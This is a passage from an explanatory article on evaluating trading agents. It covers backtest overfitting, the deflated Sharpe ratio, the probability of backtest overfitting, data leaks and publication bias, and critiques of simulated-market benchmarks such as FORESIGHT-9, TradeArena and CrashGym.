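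$$E[\max]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt y}\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $Z^{-1}$ turns a probability into a point on the bell curve (98% of draws fall below 2.05, for example), $\gamma$ is about 0.577 and $e$ about 2.718. For 50 strategies and one year the formula gives 0.423 × 2.05 + 0.577 × 2.44 = 2.28, slightly above the exact value. These are the exact averages:

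| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one-year test | Best Sharpe ratio, five-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The formula also gives a minimum length for a backtest. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect to find one that has a Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest but no skill. With two years of data, seven strategies are enough.

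Trials are rarely independent, which makes the problem somewhat milder. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule bought on the 11th business day, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search put the chance that this rule was worthless below 1%. If all 8,800 rules had been independent, the best would have reached a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. The actual result is closer to what 100 independent rules would produce, because similar rules, such as buying on the 11th day and buying on the 12th, are almost the same strategy.

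Selecting the strategy with the best past results can also be worse than choosing at random. If gains tend to reverse, that strategy is likely to do worse than the others next. Bailey and colleagues found this in simulated series that drift back slowly towards a long-run level, where a higher Sharpe ratio in the first half went with a lower one in the second.

A researcher can compare 50 settings on validation data and still get an unbiased test score by running the winner once on new data, although the winner's validation score will be inflated. If the researcher changes something after seeing the test score and tests again on the same data, the new score can be inflated too. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that even untouched data may not be truly new, because researchers remember what markets did. Someone designing an agent today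 knows that shares crashed in March 2020 and recovered quickly, and may pick a reward that suits such a year.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the search by comparing the winner with the best result that luck alone would produce, instead of with zero:

$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\hat S+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right)$$

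Here $\hat S$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period and $T$ is the number of returns. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve, where $g_3$ is their skewness and $g_4$ is their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. The threshold $S_0$ is the expected best Sharpe ratio of $N$ worthless trials. It equals the bracket in the earlier formula times the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, calls the method rather cumbersome because it needs the number of independent trials and the variance of their results as well as the winner's returns.

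Suppose the best of 50 agents has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 after one year of daily, normally distributed returns, and the 50 ratios have a standard deviation of 1. Compared with zero, the winner looks almost certain to have skill, with a value of 0.99. Compared with the threshold of 2.28, the value is only 0.59. (Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability and not a ratio.)

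If the researcher reports only 10 of the 50 trials, the threshold falls to 1.57 and the value rises to 0.82. The correction therefore depends on an honest count of trials, which is hard to get in RL. Even if its paper describes one agent, a team that tries five rewards, four sets of indicators and ten learning rates may have run 200 trials, and more if it also picks the best seed.

Harvey (2013) proposes a "haircut", a reduction of the reported Sharpe ratio that depends on how many tests came before it. A simple method is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests. A Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years has a p-value of 0.0016. With 50 tests, the adjusted p-value is 0.078, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.56, so the haircut is 44%.

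### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and their co-authors also developed a method that uses the results of all the trials, not just the winner's. They define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the trial with the best results on the data used for selection ranks below the median on other data. Their procedure estimates it as follows:

1. Put the returns of all $N$ trials side by side in a table, with one column per trial and one row per period.
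2. Cut the table into an even number of blocks of consecutive rows.
3. Use half of the blocks as in-sample data and find the trial that did best in them.
4. Rank all trials on the other half, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, and divide the winner's rank by $N+1$ to get its relative rank $\omega$.
5. Repeat for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks.
6. Count how often $\omega$ was below one half. That share is the PBO.

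The original version converts each relative rank $\omega$ into $\lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative when the winner ranks below the median, and plots the distribution of $\lambda$. There are 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 blocks.

Four invented strategies and four blocks are enough for a calculation by hand. The table gives returns in per cent, which the example simply adds up:

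| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | −4 | −2 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks:

| In-sample blocks | Winner | Winner's rank on the other blocks | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 (worst) | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | A | 3 | 0.6 |
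| 1 and 4 | A | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | C | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 4 | B | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 and 4 | C | 1 (worst) | 0.2 |

The winner ranked below the median in four of six cases, so the PBO is 67%. Strategy A has the highest total, but picking the best past performer was a poor method here. If past rankings carried no information, the PBO would be around 50%. Bailey and colleagues say it is customary to reject anything above 5%. In one of their examples, every winner had a positive Sharpe ratio in-sample, but about 78% had a negative one on the other half of the data, and the PBO was 74%. For a real investment strategy, the corresponding figures were about 3% and 4%.

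A low PBO doesn't mean that a strategy makes money. If all the trials lose money but the same one always loses least, the PBO is zero. The PBO also doesn't detect errors that all the trials share, such as assuming too low a fee. *Learning the dynamics of technical trading strategies* (Murphy and Gebbie, 2019) estimated the PBO for an online-learning algorithm that moves money towards whichever trading rules have earned most, and tested separately for profit after costs. On South African shares, the version that traded on daily data failed the profit test.

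Adding very poor strategies to the trials easily distorts the estimate. If the example also included two strategies that lose 10% in every block, the winners and their returns would stay the same, but each winner would rank above two more strategies, so the PBO would fall from 67% to 33%.

In the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) for RL methods, "in-sample" data are the data used to choose among trials, not the data used to train the networks. The PBO therefore describes the selection procedure, not a single trained agent.

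### Ten cryptocurrencies and two crashes

In 2022, Gort and colleagues applied this estimate to RL trading agents. They worried that researchers who chose agents on a single validation period, as in ordinary walk-forward testing, were mistaking a lucky fit for skill. Their agents traded ten cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, Ether and Solana, at five-minute intervals. The training data ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022, and the test data from 1 May to 27 June, when the market crashed twice.

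For each algorithm, the group randomly drew 50 combinations of six hyperparameters from a grid of 2,700, which gave a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 5%. But with 50 trials on 87 days of data, the best agent would have an expected annualised Sharpe ratio of about 4.6 even if none of the agents had any skill and their results were independent.

The researchers scored each combination of settings by combinatorial cross-validation, which divides the training data into five consecutive blocks, trains on three and validates on the other two. The score is the average over all ten possible splits. The more common K-fold method leaves out one block at a time and gives only five splits. Both methods can train an agent on data from April and validate it on data from February, so they test whether settings work in varied conditions rather than whether an agent performs well on later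 data.

Gort and colleagues then estimated the PBO from 14 blocks, rejected any agent at 10% or more, and retrained each algorithm with its best settings on all the training data. Three PPO agents differed in how the group chose their settings:

| | Estimated PBO | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| PPO, combinatorial | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| TD3, combinatorial | 9.6% | −59.1% |
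| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% (rejected) | −49.4% |
| SAC, combinatorial | 21.3% (rejected) | −59.5% |
| Equal-weight portfolio | – | −47.8% |
| S&P cryptocurrency index | – | −50.8% |

The paper's table gives little support for its conclusion that less overfitted agents earned higher returns. The agent with the lowest PBO lost 55.5%, more than the rejected walk-forward agent, and four of the five agents did worse than the equal-weight portfolio. The rank correlation between PBO and loss is 0.5, and a random ordering of five agents would give a correlation at least that high 22.5% of the time. Without the combinatorial PPO agent, the accepted agents lost 57% on average and the rejected ones 54%.

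The 10% threshold is doubtful too. The PBO measures how often winners fall below the median, and comparing that share with 10% doesn't control the rate at which good agents are wrongly rejected. Gort and colleagues nevertheless treat the threshold as a significance level that sets this rate at 10%. With the 5% limit that Bailey and colleagues mention, all five agents would have failed.

Two details may have made the PBO estimates too low. First, the grid includes learning rates of 0.0075 to 0.03, which are 25 to 100 times PPO's usual 0.0003, and one of 0.000005, which is a sixtieth of that usual rate. Some of these trials probably failed to learn anything, and failed trials lower the PBO, as in the example above. Second, the researchers averaged the ten validation series position by position. Group 2's dates come last when paired with group 1 but first when paired with group 3. If the researchers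 joined each pair in date order, returns from the same days ended up in both halves of the averaged series, so the in-sample and out-of-sample blocks weren't fully separate.

The agents also relied on information from the test period. A rule made them sell everything whenever an index of expected cryptocurrency volatility rose above 90.1. Gort and colleagues set that threshold to the index's average during the two crashes in the test, 6–12 May and 9–15 June 2022, so nobody trading on 1 May could have known it. The equal-weight portfolio had no such rule, and the paper doesn't show how the agents would have performed without the rule or with a threshold taken from earlier data.

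Even the combinatorial PPO agent's 35% loss doesn't clearly show skill. Its volatility was 48% of the equal-weight portfolio's. An investor who put 48% of the money into the ten coins in equal parts and kept the rest in cash would have had about the same volatility and lost about 23%.

The procedure is more useful than the result, because keeping the returns of all 50 trials lets others check how reliable the selection was. Most papers don't even report the number of trials. SAC had the highest probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) and did finish last, but testing whether PBO predicts later performance would require many such selections in many periods, with several seeds each, and a comparison of each winner's PBO with its later rank.

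### Leaks between the training data and the test

Counting every trial doesn't help if information from the test has already reached the agent. This often happens because of the order of the validation days. *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (EconoTimes, December 2026) describes experiments by Everesteer, which benchmarks AI trading agents. The agents ranked futures contracts by expected return over the next 20 days, which is a forecasting task and not RL. Everesteer scored them by the rank correlation between forecast and outcome. When the validation days were chosen at random, the validation score exceeded the score on private test data by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs.

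Choosing validation days at random can inflate validation scores because the returns overlap. The 20-day return that starts on Monday shares 19 of its days with the one that starts on Tuesday. If a random fifth of all days goes into validation, each validation day has a 96% chance of being next to at least one training day, so a model can score well by memorising neighbouring days. When the days were split chronologically, the median validation score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private test score. When the instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, no run's validation score was more than 0.049 above its private test score.

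Daily rewards reduce the overlap between an RL agent's outcomes, but indicators such as a 50-day average still share most of their inputs from one day to the next. Gort and colleagues criticise K-fold validation for this kind of leak but don't describe any gap between their own data groups.

**Survivorship.** A list of assets can also contain information from the future. Gort and colleagues chose ten coins with high trading volumes but don't say when they ranked them. Their list leaves out LUNA, which was one of the ten largest cryptocurrencies at the start of May 2022 and lost practically all its value within two weeks. With LUNA as an eleventh coin, the equal-weight portfolio would have lost 52.5% instead of 47.8%. An agent might have lost far more if it bought the coin as it fell. The fix is to choose assets by a rule that uses only data from before the test, and to keep those that later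 failed.

Agents built on language models have a further problem, because the model's training data may include text about the test period. The newsletter algorithmictoken, in *Strategy Lab #5 — Can LLM Agents Actually Trade?*, describes a familiar pattern of papers reporting a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 from a period that overlaps heavily with the model's training data. A model trained on years of news about NVIDIA's rise can recall it instead of predicting it. RL agents that learn from prices alone don't have this problem, but those that take a language model's ratings of news as input can.

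One remedy is to hide names and dates, as Everesteer did, although a model might still recognise a famous crash from its shape. It is safer to test only on days after the model's training data end. For a recent model, that may leave three months of test data, and an annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from three months has a standard error of about 2.

These problems seem to be widespread in language-model trading research. *Introducing SharpeBench* (Toca, 2026), which presents a benchmark meant to separate skill from luck, cites an audit of 19 studies, of which only two split their data consistently in time and only one modelled trading costs. In Zhang's audit, about half of the 75 tests deducted costs. The two audits may have covered different papers or applied different standards, so neither share is a reliable estimate for the whole field.

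### What published averages show

Publication adds another round of selection, because papers about agents that lost money are harder to publish. Bailey and colleagues compare unreported trials to an old fraud in which a manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month, the manager repeats this with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Readers of published backtests likewise see mostly the successes, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

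In a 2022 survey by Felizardo and colleagues, all 29 papers reported a profitable system, as one would expect from selection and overfitting, although some of the systems did worse than buy-and-hold. The average Sharpe ratio was 1.2, but that figure is almost meaningless. Of the 18 studies that reported a Sharpe ratio, ten gave less than 0.2 and one gave 13.89, for currencies. Leaving out that one study lowers the average to about 0.8, and the median is about 0.14. The low values are probably daily or per-minute ratios that were never annualised.

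The average can't be corrected by selecting comparable studies, because only two of the 29 surveyed papers used the same training and test periods, and both came from the same researchers. Only two used a method from another surveyed paper as a baseline. Only 11 had a separate validation period, so the other 18 may have compared their settings on the test data, as in the table at the start of this section.

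Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, attempted a statistical analysis of a larger sample. They narrowed 2,847 database records down to 167 studies. (Pippas and colleagues also reviewed 167 publications, but from an earlier period.) One reason they excluded studies was a lack of novel contributions. This is sensible for an overview of ideas, but it could remove replications, which are the studies most likely to report that a method doesn't work.

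They then looked for anything that predicts how much RL improves on traditional methods:

| Possible influence | p-value |
|---|---|
| Shaped reward instead of plain return | 0.120 |
| Number of assets | 0.362 |
| Number of input features | 0.499 |
| Length of the training period | 0.591 |
| A recession in the training data | 0.604 |
| Type of algorithm | 0.640 |

None of these is significant. Hoque and colleagues conclude that good implementation and knowledge of the market matter more than the algorithm, and that RL may be robust across market regimes. The p-values don't establish either claim, because even a large effect can fail to reach significance when studies differ in market, period, costs and definitions. The result for recessions doesn't show that agents don't need crashes in their training data.

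The paper's validation adds no evidence because it finds patterns that were built into its data. Real performance data are often confidential, so the paper uses an artificial set of 167 studies, generated to reproduce the statistical patterns in the literature. The best predictor in this set was a "complexity score", which the paper interprets as implementation quality, although it argues elsewhere that complexity matters little. The paper names survivorship bias as a major problem but doesn't measure how much it raised the published returns.

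A simple calculation shows what publication bias can do to such averages. Suppose many teams each test one agent for one year, and only results with a Sharpe ratio above 1 appear in print:

| True Sharpe ratio of every agent | Share of tests published | Average published Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8 |

The published average is nearly the same whether the agents are worthless or decent. The share of tests that stay unpublished does differ, but readers can't see it. If each team first picks the best of ten independent variants on the test data, 82% of worthless agents meet the threshold for publication.

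Competition results can include the losing entrants as well as the winner. EconoTimes describes a New York hackathon where the strongest AI agent's simulated balance rose by 75.6%, while the median agent's rose by 33%. A paper about only the winner would have given a very different impression of how the group performed.

Researchers can also publish a strategy before its test data exist. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, but committing to one strategy in advance prevented them from choosing the best of 50 strategies afterwards.

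## Tests in simulated markets

New market data arrive slowly, and crashes are rare. A simulated market can produce a thousand years of prices in an afternoon, enough to reduce the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio to about 0.03. The tester can also put a crash in every year, or run two agents through the same crash.

The estimate is very precise about the agent's performance in the one model that generated all thousand years, but it doesn't measure how much that model differs from a real market. *Advanced Strategies of Portfolio Management in the Heston Market Model* (2020) reasonably argues that results from one real market apply fully only to that market. But its claim that averages over many random paths represent "what may happen at any possible market in the world" is much too strong, because the paths all follow the assumptions of the models that generated them.

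### Four kinds of simulated market

| Kind | Where the prices come from | Do prices react to the agent's orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical paths | an equation with a few fitted numbers | no |
| Learned generator | a neural network trained on past data | usually not |
| Scripted scenario | turning points that somebody wrote, with noise in between | no |
| Simulated exchange | artificial orders, matched by an exchange's rules | yes |

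**Statistical paths.** A GARCH model, a common choice, computes tomorrow's variance from today's variance and today's return:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\alpha r_t^2+\beta\sigma_t^2$$

With returns in per cent, $\omega=0.02$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.88$, the long-run volatility is 1% a day. If the price falls 5% when volatility is at this level, the next day's volatility rises to 1.84%, and the extra variance takes about 34 days to halve. The model therefore produces periods of high volatility, as real markets do.

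Stylized facts are regularities that recur across markets and decades. Large moves are far more common than a bell curve predicts, volatile days cluster, and past returns barely predict the direction of the next one. *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* (2025) compares how well a GARCH-type model and two neural networks generate artificial S&P 500 returns, using data from 2000 to 2024. It checks whether the artificial returns match the real ones in basic statistics and stylized facts, and whether they give similar results in portfolio and risk calculations.

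Many learned market generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data while another learns to tell them from real data. A common check trains a new classifier on the same task. If it is right only half the time, the artificial data are hard to distinguish from real data. *Generating Financial Time Series by Matching Random Convolutional Features* (2026) also runs trading strategies on real and artificial data and compares their CVaR. This check is more relevant for evaluating agents, since *Beyond Visual Realism* (2026) describes generated series that look realistic in plots but collapse in trading tests.

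If a generator copied its training data, no classifier could distinguish the output from real data, but the output would add nothing new. *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework* (2026) therefore measures diversity separately from realism.

Experts can judge whether a scripted scenario is plausible and whether its prices are consistent with each other, and a program can check that the price path follows the script. There is no real outcome to compare the scenario with, because the future it describes is invented.

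All the statistical checks also apply to simulated exchanges. According to *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025), researchers also compare how artificial and real traders behave, because stylized facts exist only for some features of a market. The most important check for a trading agent is whether prices respond realistically to its orders.

### FORESIGHT-9 and its nine invented futures

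*FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model trading agents, not RL agents, on nine scripted scenarios from July 2026 to the end of 2035. Three AI agents, acting as policy strategist, macroeconomist and chief analyst, each proposed three crises and debated them over three rounds, after which all nine were kept. The crises include a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, a disorderly fall of the yen, a bank run driven by algorithms and a pandemic followed by an automation boom.

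Each future has four or five stages, and the script gives the assets' prices at the end of each. In between, a random path connects the two ends:

$$\ell_u=\frac{T-u}{T}\,\ell_0+\frac uT\,\ell_T+\sigma\left(B_u-\frac uT B_T\right)$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the logarithm of the price $u$ days into a stage of $T$ days, and $B$ is a random walk. The first two terms give a straight line from the starting price to the scripted final price. The last term adds noise that is zero at both ends, so if the script takes copper from 100 to 150 in 500 days, the price fluctuates but ends at 150. The group set the size of the noise, $\sigma$, from the volatility of 2020 to 2026.

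The agents came from two frameworks, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, which search for formulas that predict returns and keep the best in a library. Each framework ran with two language models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Every ten trading days, an agent could reallocate its account among 15 markets: eight stock indices, gold, copper, oil, two cryptocurrencies and two government bond yields. It had to stay fully invested and paid 0.03% on the money it moved. Each of the four pairings of framework and model ran in nine simulated futures, for a total of 36 runs.

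Luo and colleagues also froze each configuration's policy as of July 2026 and replayed it on real prices from the previous six years:

| Configuration | Annual return in the replay | Rank in the replay | Median rank in the futures | Futures in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, DeepSeek | 21.6% | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AlphaCrafter, GPT | 18.8% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| FactorMiner, GPT | 17.2% | 3 | 1 | 5 |
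| AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | 16.1% | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. For four agents, this is $1-\frac{1}{10}\sum d^2$, where $d$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks. In the yen scenario, the configurations in the table finished fourth, third, first and second. The squared differences are 9, 1, 4 and 4, so the correlation is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Across the nine futures, the correlations ranged from −1.0 to +0.8, with a median of −0.8 and a mean of −0.42.

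I don't think a median of −0.8 means investors should pick the agent with the worst backtest. With only four agents, one random ordering in six gives a correlation of −0.8 or lower, and the nine futures aren't independent trials, since the same four configurations compete in each. When the group ranked the agents by Sharpe ratio instead of return, the median was −0.20 and the mean about zero. The replay also covers the same years the agents learned their policies from, so it rewards overfitting. The group chose this deliberately, but the result therefore doesn't show how well a proper out-of-sample backtest would have predicted results in the futures.

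### Equal weighting in the nine futures

Luo and colleagues ran three simple portfolios through the same futures:

| | Mean return | Median Sharpe ratio | Agent runs beaten, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, rebalanced every ten days | 70.2% | 0.70 | 31 |
| Weights inverse to recent volatility | 70.4% | 0.69 | 31 |
| Equal weight, never rebalanced | 22.0% | 0.13 | 3 |

The best configuration, FactorMiner with GPT, returned 77.8% on average, more than the rebalanced portfolio. But its maximum drawdown was deeper than the rebalanced portfolio's in eight of the nine futures, and its Sharpe ratio was higher in only two.

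Whether the agents look good or bad depends on the baseline, and the way the group built the price paths probably favours the rebalanced one. Rebalancing gains when prices move apart and come back, and the formula above always pulls the noise back to zero. For example, if asset A doubles and then halves while B stays flat, an investor who puts 50 dollars in each and waits ends with 100. An investor who rebalances after the rise has 75 in each and ends with 112.50. The untouched portfolio's return depends only on the first and last prices, so the noise in between can't raise it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the 48-percentage-point gap isn't an estimate of what rebalancing earns in real markets.

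In the Hormuz future, AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek earned 86.3%, more than the other three agents. But its records show that its library of formulas was empty by the end and its portfolio had drifted towards equal weights. An equal-weight portfolio earned 93.2% in that future. The return alone would suggest a skilful agent, although the part meant to adapt to the market had stopped working.

The benchmark has other limits. The group ran each configuration once per future, so luck in a single run may explain some of the differences. The futures have no probabilities, so an average over them isn't an expected return. The rebalanced portfolio gained at least 25% in every future, despite the crises. The random noise has no fat tails, so a one-day crash like the S&P 500's 12% fall on 16 March 2020 is very unlikely. Trading volume stays constant and each day opens at the previous close, so an agent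 that relies on volume or overnight gaps gets no signal from them.

### TradeArena's synthetic and historical results disagree

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) presents TradeArena, a test platform for language-model agents. The agent in the following two tests, however, follows fixed rules and buys based on recent price trends and news signals. A risk gate caps the size of its positions, and simulated execution adds fees, delays and rejected orders.

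Xue generated 120 markets, from calm to crisis-level volatility, with rising and falling trends and four kinds of extreme price move. The agent and a buy-and-hold portfolio traded in each, which makes the market the unit of comparison:

| Agent minus buy-and-hold | Markets | Difference in total return (95% interval) | Reduction in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All markets | 120 | +15.3 points (12.2 to 18.4) | 24.3 points |
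| Crisis-level volatility only | 30 | +4.9 points (−4.6 to 14.4) | 19.9 points |

The agent earned more than buy-and-hold in 84% of the markets and had a smaller drawdown in 98%. Its return advantage is uncertain in the crisis markets, which are the most important test of a risk-aware agent.

On real prices of the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether, the ranking by return reversed:

| Window | Return, agent | Return, buy-and-hold | Maximum drawdown, agent | Maximum drawdown, buy-and-hold |
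|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −34.2% | 36.6% | 62.6% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 46.4% | 25.3% | 38.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 60.7% | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 37.2% |
| Average | 9.0% | 22.1% | 27.2% | 44.3% |

The smaller drawdowns don't prove skill, because holding 58% of the money in the buy-and-hold portfolio and the rest in cash would have cut the worst drawdown by roughly as much, with an average return of about 13%.

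Xue's experiments point to a likely reason for the reversal. In the platform's basic synthetic markets, an agent that used only price trends returned 42.6%, about the same as the full agent's 42.3%, while one that used only news returned 5.3%. Trends in these markets evidently tend to continue, as the agent bets they will. The agent's average Sharpe ratio was 7.7 there but 0.5 on five years of real prices, which suggests that the high ratio reflects the simulated market more than the agent's skill.

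The narrow interval around the 15.3 points doesn't account for this, because it covers only the variation between markets from one generator, and a 121st market from that generator would have the same kind of trend. The historical evidence is instead limited by its small sample, since four overlapping windows from five years contain little independent information.

Drawdown was lower in both tests, but the risk gate contributed little to the reduction in the synthetic one. Switching the gate off in the 120 synthetic markets deepened the drawdown by only 1.5 points and raised the return by 4.5 points. Most of the reduction probably came from selling after prices fell, which can limit losses in a long decline even where the rule earns no extra return.

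Assumptions about execution mattered even more. The agent would have returned 96.5% over the five historical years with ideal execution, compared with 13.6% under the simulated frictions. A gap this large is surprising for weekly trades in three of the world's most heavily traded assets, so the execution model's settings may have driven the historical result too.

### Training against an adversary and testing on real prices

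Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, use artificial data only for training. Their RL agents trade one exchange-traded fund at a time, either betting on a rise, betting on a fall or staying out. Training works as follows:

1. A GAN learns to produce fund prices that fit 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates.
2. A second RL agent, the adversary, shifts the indicators within limits. It earns more when the trading agent earns less.
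3. The GAN turns the shifted indicators into prices, and the trading agent trades on them without being told about the shift. A separate network estimates the likely state of the market from what the agent observes.
4. Each side trains against the average of its opponent's past policies. Training against only the latest one could leave the two chasing each other in circles.

In short, the trading agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

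$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi^{\alpha}}\,V_{\pi}(s,b)$$

where $\pi^\alpha$ is the adversary's policy, $s$ the observed state, $b$ the agent's estimate of the hidden state and $V$ the expected total reward.

The artificial prices resembled real prices more closely than those from five other generators did. For example, their correlations with economic indicators differed from those of real prices by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.46 for the other generators.

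The test used real prices of nine funds covering shares, commodities and currencies, with 2018–2020 for validation and 2021–2024 for testing. These are averages over the nine funds, calculated from the paper's results:

| | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| Random shifts instead of an adversary | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Adversary, but no price generator | 8.9% | 20.6% |
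| DQN, a standard RL algorithm | 9.7% | 25.5% |
| Buy-and-hold | −0.2% | 35.7% |

The full method had the highest return on seven of the nine funds and the smallest drawdown on five. The second and third rows suggest that the generator and the adversary both contributed. These results are stronger evidence than a good score inside a simulator because the test data are real, so flaws in the generator can make the agent worse but can't inflate its score.

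The paper's main results give one number per method and fund, with no spread across seeds. In one comparison, the version with random shifts has exactly the same return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown as an unrelated method on the fund that tracks the British pound, which is suspicious. The test period also seems shorter than stated. The paper reports that holding the S&P 500 fund earned 7.7% a year, but the index rose 57% from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, or about 14% a year by the paper's formula. The figures fit better if the test ended around the start of 2024.

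Xia and colleagues write that their method does better in extreme events like the COVID pandemic. The crash of March 2020 falls in the validation period, so it isn't part of the test. Their case study covers a single metals fund during the volatility of 2022, when interest rates and inflation rose.

### Exchanges that respond to orders

In the markets described so far, an agent's orders don't affect the prices it trades at later. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) distinguishes two effects of an order on the price. The direct effect is that the order uses up the best offers, which a simulation can calculate from a recorded order book (the list of all waiting orders). The indirect effect is that other traders react, which recorded data can't reproduce.

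ABIDES, a widely used simulator, fills an artificial exchange with hand-programmed traders. These traders can respond to the agent, and *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a tester can repeat a run with the same seed and change only one trader. But according to *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), it is hard to reproduce the fine structure of real order flow with hand-programmed traders.

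Newer simulators learn from data how to generate orders. In *TradeFM*, a JPMorgan project, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 524 million parameters on trading in more than 9,000 US stocks. The network predicts the next order, a simulated exchange matches it with waiting orders, and the new price goes back into the network before the next prediction. An outside agent's orders can enter the same loop.

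The simulator passes several realism checks. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated ten-second returns was 0.013, compared with 0.039 for a standard statistical model of order arrivals and 0.376 for traders who act at random. Spreads were slightly less realistic than in the statistical model, which matters for trading costs. The price fell when the researchers injected ten times the usual number of sell orders and rose when they injected extra buy orders.

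That experiment gets the direction of market impact right, but not necessarily its size. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, measured the size in five other learned simulators. They split a large order into 100 small ones, fed them into each simulated market at about 10% of trading activity, and compared the result with the square-root rule for market impact, which they wrote as $Y\sigma(Q/V)^{\beta}$. In real markets, $\beta$ and $Y$ are both around 0.5.

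To separate the direct effect of executing an order from the network's reaction to it, the researchers ran each order twice. In one run, the network's input included the orders. In the other, the exchange executed the orders but the network's input left them out, so only the direct effect remained. The price moved at least three times as far in the first run for all 25 combinations of simulator and stock. The networks had learned to react to large orders, although they were trained only to predict the next message.

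The simulators reacted too strongly to orders, however. The exponent $\beta$ ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. At an exponent of 1, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far instead of twice as far. $Y$ was between 1.7 and 19 for stocks in the training data and between 12 and 50 for a stock outside it. In real markets, the price recovers by a third to a half after a large order ends, but none of the simulators showed a credible recovery.

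An RL agent could learn a poor trading strategy in a simulator where the price never recovers between trades. Spreading a large order over time saves money partly because of that recovery, so without it the agent has little reason to wait. The usual realism scores don't reliably identify a better simulator. Simulators with more realistic order flow were closer to the real price-impact rule for some stocks and further from it for others.

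These simulators also cover short periods. Each TradeFM run contains 1,024 orders and cancellations, which is two to five minutes of trading in a busy stock. Such short runs suit agents that execute orders, but not agents that choose a portfolio once a day. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues suggest training agents in their simulator, but say its value for such uses still needs to be confirmed.

### CrashGym runs every alternative

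A backtest of a crash shows what happened after the agent's decision, but not how the same market would have reacted to a different decision. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) runs each alternative in a simulated exchange. Its agents are language models acting as regulators rather than traders. Before a crash, an agent must either force a trader using borrowed money to sell half of their position, or support the market with a standing offer to buy.

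The crash starts with a sale of 160 to 240 units, and the price drop then causes further drops. For example, if buy orders at the ten best prices total 400 units, a sale of 200 units permanently lowers the market maker's quotes by 40 × 200 / 400 = 20 price steps. The market maker responds by offering less, down to a quarter of the normal amount, so the next sale moves the price further. If the indebted trader's equity gets too low, it has to sell as well, which can trigger more forced sales. The tester can switch each of these mechanisms on or off.

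For each market, the program runs both interventions with the same random numbers, so the artificial traders that act at random make the same choices in both runs. The score is the agent's regret (the better intervention's result minus the chosen one's), which cannot be measured in a real market.

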